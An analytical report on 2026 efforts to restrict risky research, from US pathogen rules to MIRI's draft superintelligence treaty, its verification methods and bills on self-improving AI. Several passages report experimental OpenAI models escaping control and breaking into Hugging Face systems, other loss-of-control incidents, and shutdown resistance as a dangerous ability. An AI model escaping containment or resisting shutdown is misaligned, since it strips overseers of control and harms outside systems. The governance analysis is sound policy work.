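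The new rules came in July 2026. The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund any experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at one of seven outcomes, achieve it, or carry a substantial risk of achieving it, and the result could seriously harm society. The seven outcomes are:

- making a germ more harmful, which includes building organisms from mirror-image molecules
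- helping it to defeat immunity or vaccines
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it hardier or more contagious
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating one that is extinct or eradicated

Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes must go through review. The scientist declares in writing whether a project could qualify. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess the risks and benefits and plan safeguards. A single national board then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists said their work was harmless. If funded work unexpectedly leads to one of these outcomes, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution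 that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

The penalties are serious and the procedure is fairly clear, but the definition is not. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of named germs. A list is easy to apply but misses any germ nobody thought to include, so the government replaced it with a judgement about risk that applies to every germ. Lawmakers face a similar choice with AI, between a compute threshold that anybody can check and a judgement about whether a system is dangerous.

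Some scientists worry that the policy will restrict too much research. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks it could turn out anywhere between too permissive and too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The tuberculosis projects give the critics some support. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd main target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks. The rule may affect these projects because biologists often study drug-resistant strains to learn how a medicine works, and drug resistance is on the rule's list of outcomes. The American Society for Microbiology also objects to the broad categories. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function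 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

Agencies had 120 days to explain how they would apply the policy. In late November 2026, shortly after that deadline, the projects that the NIH had flagged were still listed as paused, pending the agency's instructions, in *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes. Some had been waiting for well over a year.

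### Private and secret work

Under the 2026 policy, a university that takes federal life sciences funds must identify any dangerous virus research it does with private money and report it every year. The government only encourages the university to stop that research. A laboratory with no federal funds does not have to report, although ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. According to the policy, ending all such work in the United States would take a new law. The policy is weaker on privately funded research than the older recombinant DNA guidelines, which bind every relevant project at a funded institution.

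Secret government programmes are a larger gap. The National Library of Medicine's history calls the 1974 moratorium "universally observed", but nobody could check this in the Soviet Union, where scientists appear to have carried on with recombinant DNA experiments. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans developing or keeping such weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet government had signed it but secretly kept its weapons programme going for two decades. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites to work on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

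This supports Koonin's fear that closed societies would cheat while open ones complied. But the convention has no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence of how countries would behave under a treaty that has them.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference is funding. The NIH could govern recombinant DNA research because nearly everyone in the field depended on its money, while frontier AI developers pay for their own research. A government could still attach research rules to something else these companies want, such as federal contracts. The 2026 virus policy suggests this approach, since unfunded institutions may lose eligibility for such contracts under it. But a company that earns most of its money from private customers could turn the contracts down, so the threat of losing them would be weaker than the NIH's threat to withhold funding.

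The first pause was also fairly easy because little money was at stake. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, as Berg and colleagues noted in the conference statement, and the scientists who stopped lost some months of experiments. Some still thought even modest precautions too expensive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale told a 1973 meeting that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer. By contrast, an AI company that stopped work today would risk losing customers to its rivals.

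The number of people involved is harder to compare. Asilomar brought together much of the field in one conference centre. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risks, thought that even among biologists a voluntary consensus "would be far harder to achieve today" because the community had grown and commerce had made it more competitive. Loke accepts that AI as a whole may be too large for an agreement like Asilomar's, but thinks agreement is more likely if it only has to include the groups trying to build human-level systems. That seems right for frontier training, which few companies can afford. It is less convincing for research on methods, since outsiders invented the hyper-connections that DeepSeek later repaired and used.

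Biologists can also judge a hazard in advance better than AI researchers can. A scientist knows before recombining DNA whether it comes from a harmless bacterium or a tumour virus. Forecasts of the hazard may be wrong, and in the 1970s they usually overestimated the danger, but they give a committee a basis for its decision. An AI researcher who proposes a more stable way to train a network can say very little about what the resulting model will be able to do. Staff at Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview only after they had started using it.

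The Asilomar approach to this kind of ignorance was to start with strict precautions and relax them as evidence came in. That worked because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same, so each safe experiment was evidence about the next. AI models change with every generation, so a good safety record for this year's models is weaker evidence about more capable ones. A regulator who kept relaxing the rules because of that record might do so just as the danger grew.

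The last point of comparison is the physical facility. A dangerous virus exists only once somebody has made it in a laboratory, and the American policy relies on this. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new germs, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a project plans to build the design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology in the meantime. From July 2027, there will also be a check between design and laboratory work, because federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with the national screening policy.

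Koonin thinks AI has no equivalent of this checkpoint. But frontier training is easier to control than biology in one respect, because it depends on large data centres, which an inspector could find more easily than a hidden virus laboratory. Much recombinant DNA work needed only an ordinary laboratory bench, and smaller experiments on AI methods are more like that work.

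## A draft treaty to restrict AI research, and how it would be checked

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research starts from this difference between large data centres and small experiments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The four authors, one of whom is Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that building superintelligence with current methods would lead to human extinction. They want the halt to last until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades, and they accept that neither government is ready to sign.

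The draft is useful even to readers who think this danger is remote, because it has to settle practical questions that a general call for a pause can leave open, such as which research to forbid, who decides, and how a rival country could check compliance.

### Why the draft restricts both chips and research

The first half of the scheme limits training. Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

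To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft emphasizes hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but most AI chips come from one designer, one manufacturer and one maker of the machines needed to produce them.

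Better algorithms would make these limits less effective, as they do any compute threshold. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, although its authors think this is normally a bad idea.

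They also want the restrictions to apply worldwide. Some American lawmakers have proposed national bans on superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

### What Article VIII forbids

Article VIII restricts four types of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
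- methods for spreading a training run across many separate sites, or for evading the computing limits in other ways
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft treaty would leave research on particular applications unrestricted if it does not advance AI's general abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

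A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue with controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division. Prohibited research would be illegal, and governments would also have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The ban is this broad because a company in one country might hire a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third. In the United States, the publishing rule would raise the free speech problems that Mark and Scher describe.

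The definition is the weakest part of Article VIII. In 1974, Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to put off experiments that any molecular biologist could recognise. The definition's terms "significantly" and "dramatically" are much less clear to an AI researcher. The mHC method made large training runs more stable, which a reasonable official could call either a significant advance or routine maintenance. The exemption for applications is also hard to apply in advance. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so in 2017 their project could have looked like work on a single application.

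The draft has a better rule for medium-sized training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors don't have to predict whether a new method is dangerous, because anything missing from the list is forbidden until somebody adds it. Useful methods would have to wait for approval, but researchers would know the rule beforehand. Below 10²² FLOP, scientists would still rely on the vaguer definition.

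The Research Controls division could change the boundaries between free, controlled and prohibited work. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

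This is far faster than American rule-making. It would also be harsh on scientists, whose lawful projects could become crimes overnight. They could ask the division to reconsider, but only governments could use the treaty's dispute procedure. Another problem is that either power could veto a lasting restriction on a method it wanted for itself.

### How much computing an experiment needs

How easily a government could detect forbidden research depends partly on how much computing the research needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation whose original paper gave enough detail, it adds up the computing used in that paper's experiments.

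About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2. A separate cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

To see how small this is, take eight H100s and an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Suppose the researcher uses 8-bit numbers and gets half of the theoretical speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculations. Then:

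- each chip performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second
- eight chips perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵
- 10²¹ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) is about 126,000 seconds, or a day and a half

The experiment would take three days with 16-bit numbers. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, eight H100s could have repeated the published experiments behind some well-known methods even faster.

| Method | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
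|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments for a model to read | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 19 minutes |
| Transformer | Lets a network relate each word to all the others | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside a network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Makes a transformer faster and less hungry for memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 22 hours |

Under the draft treaty, anyone could own eight H100s without declaring them. The 10²¹ FLOP experiment would use a tenth of the computing that needs approval, and the chips would draw 5.6 kilowatts, far too little to show up in satellite images. A laboratory with the full 16 chips could run about 500 such experiments a year. Only the purpose of the experiments would break the treaty. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of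 this size.

The best reply is that a promising small experiment is only a first step. Barnett counted what researchers published, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small tests but scale poorly. The mHC team, for example, used fairly large training runs to test its repair. Some methods also need many chips at once, even if they perform few operations. ZeRO, a memory-saving technique in Barnett's list, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, which would be well over the treaty's limit.

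Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) support this reply with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much for an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. By extrapolation, they attribute most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

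This result also weakens the case for restricting research. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a cap on those runs would by itself slow progress in algorithms, and the threefold annual improvement would overstate how quickly the chip limits would become obsolete. But the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. And although the transformer's full value appeared only in large training runs, its inventors needed very little computing to find it. A secret team could discover a similar method on permitted hardware, even if it couldn't confirm the method's full value on that hardware.

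The amount of computing used in such research is growing. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, Barnett found that the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to detect. But this trend comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett expects that under a strict cap researchers would use computing more sparingly, and might concentrate on methods that suit small computers, which would do the treaty the most harm.

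### Twenty-eight ways to check

If inspectors can't find the experiments, they have to rely more on the people who run them and on the places where the results would be useful. Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a government running a secret project with good security and perhaps hidden data centres. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very capable but known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach.

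Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight help to uncover secret projects, twelve monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading. Some, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't really checks, but they could make a rival country more confident that the treaty is being followed.

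**Whistleblower rewards.** An employee of a secret laboratory could report it through a protected channel and receive money or asylum. The model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. But a government may see a reward as payment for betraying the country. A project with a large staff can also avoid quick exposure, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

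**Interviews.** Inspectors would regularly ask researchers what they have been working on. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Researchers could lie, however, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher would let an official from the researcher's own country sit in to prevent misconduct, but if that country had a secret programme, the researcher might fear that official more than anyone else.

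The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No country has ever used this right. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 inspections a year in each country, but its Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own laboratories, which is a serious flaw in a treaty mainly between those two countries.

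**Resident auditors.** The treaty would put auditors inside high-risk AI organisations, like the resident inspectors that American nuclear plants have had since 1978. These auditors could follow daily work instead of relying on occasional reports. But the United States and China would supply the auditors, so an American company might have to admit Chinese officials to its research offices. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

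**Registering research plans.** Scientists at high-risk organisations would submit their plans for review before starting, much as American universities require for experiments on people. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a violator would have had to avoid registration. However, reviewers would have to predict what the research might lead to, which AI researchers themselves do badly.

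**Automated code review.** An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment records and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. The system would protect trade secrets better than a human auditor would. Scher considers automated checks the best way to monitor declared organisations. Inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and they would have to trust an AI system to enforce limits on AI.

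Scher also favours reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would enforce the draft's approved list. A secret team could invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to benefit from it. Inspectors at that cluster would look for techniques that aren't on the list, so nobody would need to find the original experiment. This check fails if the team also has a large hidden data centre.

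### Whether researchers would comply

The number of people to watch may be manageable. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 contributors named in reports on six recent models. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The essential group is probably smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to build a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of relevant researchers.

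Most AI researchers would probably obey the law. A criminal ban would frighten off investors and employers, and many researchers would not want to risk prison or their reputation. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

Even the upper end of that range would make a large difference. If methods improve threefold each year, the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about two years. With a tenth of the effort, the same fall would take about 21 years if progress slowed in proportion. Progress might not slow that much, particularly if the researchers who continued were the most talented or had government support. But the treaty could still achieve a good deal without catching every small experiment, as long as it kept most researchers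 out of the field.

### Secret state programmes and surveillance

Deterrence works much less well on governments. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000, which could reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. They also think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and such chips leave fewer official records to follow.

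Barnett points out that a government would find it hard to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. This offers some protection against cheating, but an honest government would still have to convince its rivals that it had no such programme.

Countries outside the treaty could also continue. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter such projects without every country's participation. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes against AI facilities, even for breaches of Article VIII, which restricts research. Milder measures such as sanctions would come first unless the matter was urgent. Allowing attacks over research seems dangerous because evidence of forbidden research would often be much more ambiguous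 than evidence of an illegal data centre, so a government could attack another country by mistake.

Researchers would bear most of the surveillance. Besides interviewing them, the authorities might track their employment, put monitoring software on their work computers or make them work in secure rooms without personal devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more than their treaty would. That answer should persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it is much less convincing for anyone who doubts this. It also provides no safeguard against a government keeping the surveillance after the need has passed.

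Another objection is that a halt might slow the safety research meant to make it safe to lift the halt. Many safety researchers want to experiment on capable models, and some hope that such models will do much of the safety research. The draft lets officials approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, but its authors think it would be reckless to rely on automated safety research. Whether the treaty would give researchers useful time depends heavily on who is right about this.

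### Automated research and the closing window

Many of these checks assume people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement comes into force. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying these companies were close to fully automating their research. The signatories asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of this work through international coordination.

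Automating AI research would make small secret projects much more dangerous. A government would no longer need to recruit scarce experts, who might expose the project in a way that copies of a model can't. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could scan what models write for signs of forbidden research, or allow chips to run only approved models. But these checks work only on chips that inspectors already monitor, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The treaty would therefore be much easier to enforce if it took effect before AI systems could automate the research.

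In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes fifteen ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI. He puts them in four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, the training limits stop working, somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. He rates each by how easily governments could reverse it. They could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors if relations improved, for example, but progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse.

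Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost relatively little, because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Under these proposals, governments would track AI chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places, and require companies to report on their models' abilities. The United States and China would also begin sharing information. These measures would preserve governments' ability to find large computers, but they would not restrict research, so researchers could keep publishing methods that make such computers less necessary.

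## Bills of 2026 to ban or slow self-improving AI

Between September and December 2026, American lawmakers proposed several laws that would apply to AI research itself. Most target recursive self-improvement, which Scher expected to make secret projects more dangerous and a treaty harder to enforce. By early December none had passed.

### Why lawmakers turned to research

AI systems were already doing a growing share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

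In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Del Schlangen reported in Reason, a libertarian magazine.

Lawmakers were also reacting to accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's control and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models got access to outside networks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. A law that applied only after a model's release would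 not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the models were still being tested.

Supporters of the bills don't expect companies to slow down on their own. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. Adler thinks companies neglect basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind." A law could slow all the leading companies at once, so that a careful one would not lose ground to its American rivals.

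### Proposals in Congress and Britain

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the American government. The first definition is much broader than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because a system only has to match humans, and not at every task.

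The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown commands. Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

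The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Casar has said he wants the new Congress to take up a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a narrower ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license frontier models. Employees could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. As of 29 September, Khanna had shared a summary and still planned to introduce the bill (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving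 AI, CNBC reports*).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would instead let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A speed limit would need an agreed measure of capability, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which leave out much of what researchers do. The MONITOR Act, another proposal in Congress, would require approval before release.

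Britain has a bill to ban superintelligent AI as well, as Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September.

### California's AB 1

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on 7 December 2026, the first day of their new session. Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsor two of the bills, AB 1 and SB 27. In California, a bill's sponsors can include outside groups that promote it.

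AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. It is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face break-in, was serious enough to require a report under SB 53, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). AB 1 would require companies to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

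The bill would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and it counts recursive self-improvement as such a risk (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would have to admit evaluators assigned by the state. In an emergency, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

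AB 1 would therefore let a company continue its research unless an assessment or incident revealed a problem, while SB 27 would slow the research even if no problem was found.

### How SB 27 would slow research

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, has the most detailed limits on research of any of these bills. Its main limits apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Becker expects it to apply to the five fastest-moving companies, which he hasn't named.

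Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) advised the Secure AI Project on SB 27. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they support the bill but find many weaknesses in it. They describe two main limits, both of which would start on 1 April 2027.

The first is a cap on the percentage of its computing that a company may use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage.

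If a law caps the percentage of a company's computing that can go to research, the amount allowed for research rises in proportion to the computing the company uses for everything else. Under a 40% cap, a company that uses 60 units of computing to serve customers could use 40 for research. If its customers' use doubled to 120 units, it could use 80 for research.

A company with many customers could therefore do far more research than one with few, and every company would have a reason to expand its sales. Some people in the industry dislike the percentage caps. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, who posts about AI under that name, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of them, though he supports other parts of the bill.

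The second limit is a waiting period. After last changing a frontier model's weights, a company would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research and development, or using its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. During the wait, the company could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and run it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank too.

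Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately and the waiting period to matter most once AI systems can do all the research. If each generation of models could then build the next in a month, a six-month wait would reduce the number of generations from twelve a year to about two, because a model finished in January could not start work on its successor until July.

The companies would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and serving customers. The reports would describe what the models can do and include surveys of how much AI speeds up employees' work. The public would learn much more from these reports than from the companies' occasional voluntary posts.

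The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months. From July 2027 it could also slow progress in other ways or require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety. Either step would first require a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). These decisions would take a lot of technical judgement, and an emergency agency would probably have to hire AI experts to make them.

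Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, which has no criminal penalties. A court could order a company to comply and fine it for each day of each violation. The maximum daily fine per violation would be $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever was greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank as well. A company that spends billions on research might be willing to pay $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, so whether the penalty deters companies will depend on the percentage.

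### Ways around SB 27

The most serious loophole is that the limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could use a smaller model for its research as soon as the model was trained. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that the company could use only after waiting several months.

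Whether they are right depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the best model a company may use after the wait took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a new model trained with a tenth of that computing could match it once methods became ten times more efficient. That would take about seven months at Barnett's high estimate of 60-fold improvement a year, and about 25 months at the low estimate of threefold. The exemption would therefore do little harm if progress were slow, but it would weaken the bill badly if AI sped up research, which is when the waiting period would matter most. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

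Companies could also make their research look smaller. SB 27 counts operations and lets each company choose how to count them. For example, a company might use half its chips for research, with 16-bit numbers, and half to serve customers, with 8-bit numbers. Chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the company could report that research took only about a third of its computing.

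A large company could also get around the limits by letting others do the research. A start-up could use the large company's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and its use would not count towards the large company's cap. The large company might then get the results. Under the formula above, selling more computing to such customers might also raise the amount of research the large company could do itself.

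Inspectors would have trouble catching any of this in the first 18 months, because independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028 and the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then.

The bill also leaves out foreign companies that don't meet its conditions. Lifland and colleagues hope, quite optimistically, that SB 27 could gain about a year. This is longer than the six months Scher and colleagues expected from a complete American halt, but SB 27 would only slow American companies, so Chinese ones would take longer to catch up. American companies could still lose much of their lead in a year's delay, unless other countries agreed to slow down too.

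### What counts as self-improvement

A company that already uses AI throughout its research would need to know which uses these bills forbid. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) gives two hard cases: a coding agent that improves the software a company uses to train its models, and an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. The table includes a third, in which a person downloads an existing model that can automate some AI research.

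| Case | Sanders and Casar's ban | Khanna's ban | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent speeds up a company's training software | Illegal if the model can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Unclear, because people still set the goal | Legal after the waiting period, but counts towards the cap |
| An agent runs experiments and selects the best | Probably illegal, because the agent automates research | Possibly illegal without approval, if the results improve the agent's own model | Legal after the waiting period, but counts towards the cap |
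| A person keeps a downloaded model that can automate some AI research | Probably illegal | Probably legal | Legal |

Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, distinguishes a limited improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. The distinction makes sense but is hard to apply. Faster training software is a limited improvement, but it also lets a company run more experiments, which speeds up every later improvement. Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

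The Sanders bill has the greatest difficulty with existing models. Schlangen points out that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Instead, it would ban any system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, described as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a banned system, even internally.

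The bill's sponsors say in their press release that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI." If so, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use and sell. Its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a researcher could be guilty without meaning to break the law.

The best defence of this breadth is that the sponsors want to stop advanced development now. A ban that took effect only at complete self-improvement might come too late, since companies could automate the work gradually without crossing an obvious line. This is a good reason to restrict what developers do, but a weaker one for punishing people for merely possessing a model. A programmer who downloaded a model to write ordinary software could face the same 20-year maximum as a company building its successor. MIRI's researchers are at least as worried about superintelligence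 as the sponsors are, but Barnett's scheme would leave existing models running. Khanna's version seems easier to defend because it depends more on what a model does, though his summary doesn't explain how much human involvement would make the research legal.

SB 27 mostly avoids this problem. Both the coding agent and the experimenting agent would count towards the research cap, so officials would not have to decide which was truly improving itself. But the bill still depends on separating frontier research from other work. An agent that made training more stable could be doing safety work, which the waiting period allows, or capabilities research, which it doesn't. Lifland and colleagues think the waiting period may need a more specific definition to be enforceable.

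### Banning a capability or capping computing

A ban based on capability targets the danger directly. It doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, since a model that can automate research is illegal however little computing power it took to train. But a developer can't be sure what a model can do until after training it, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Under the Sanders bill, a company might therefore break the law before learning that the system it had built was illegal.

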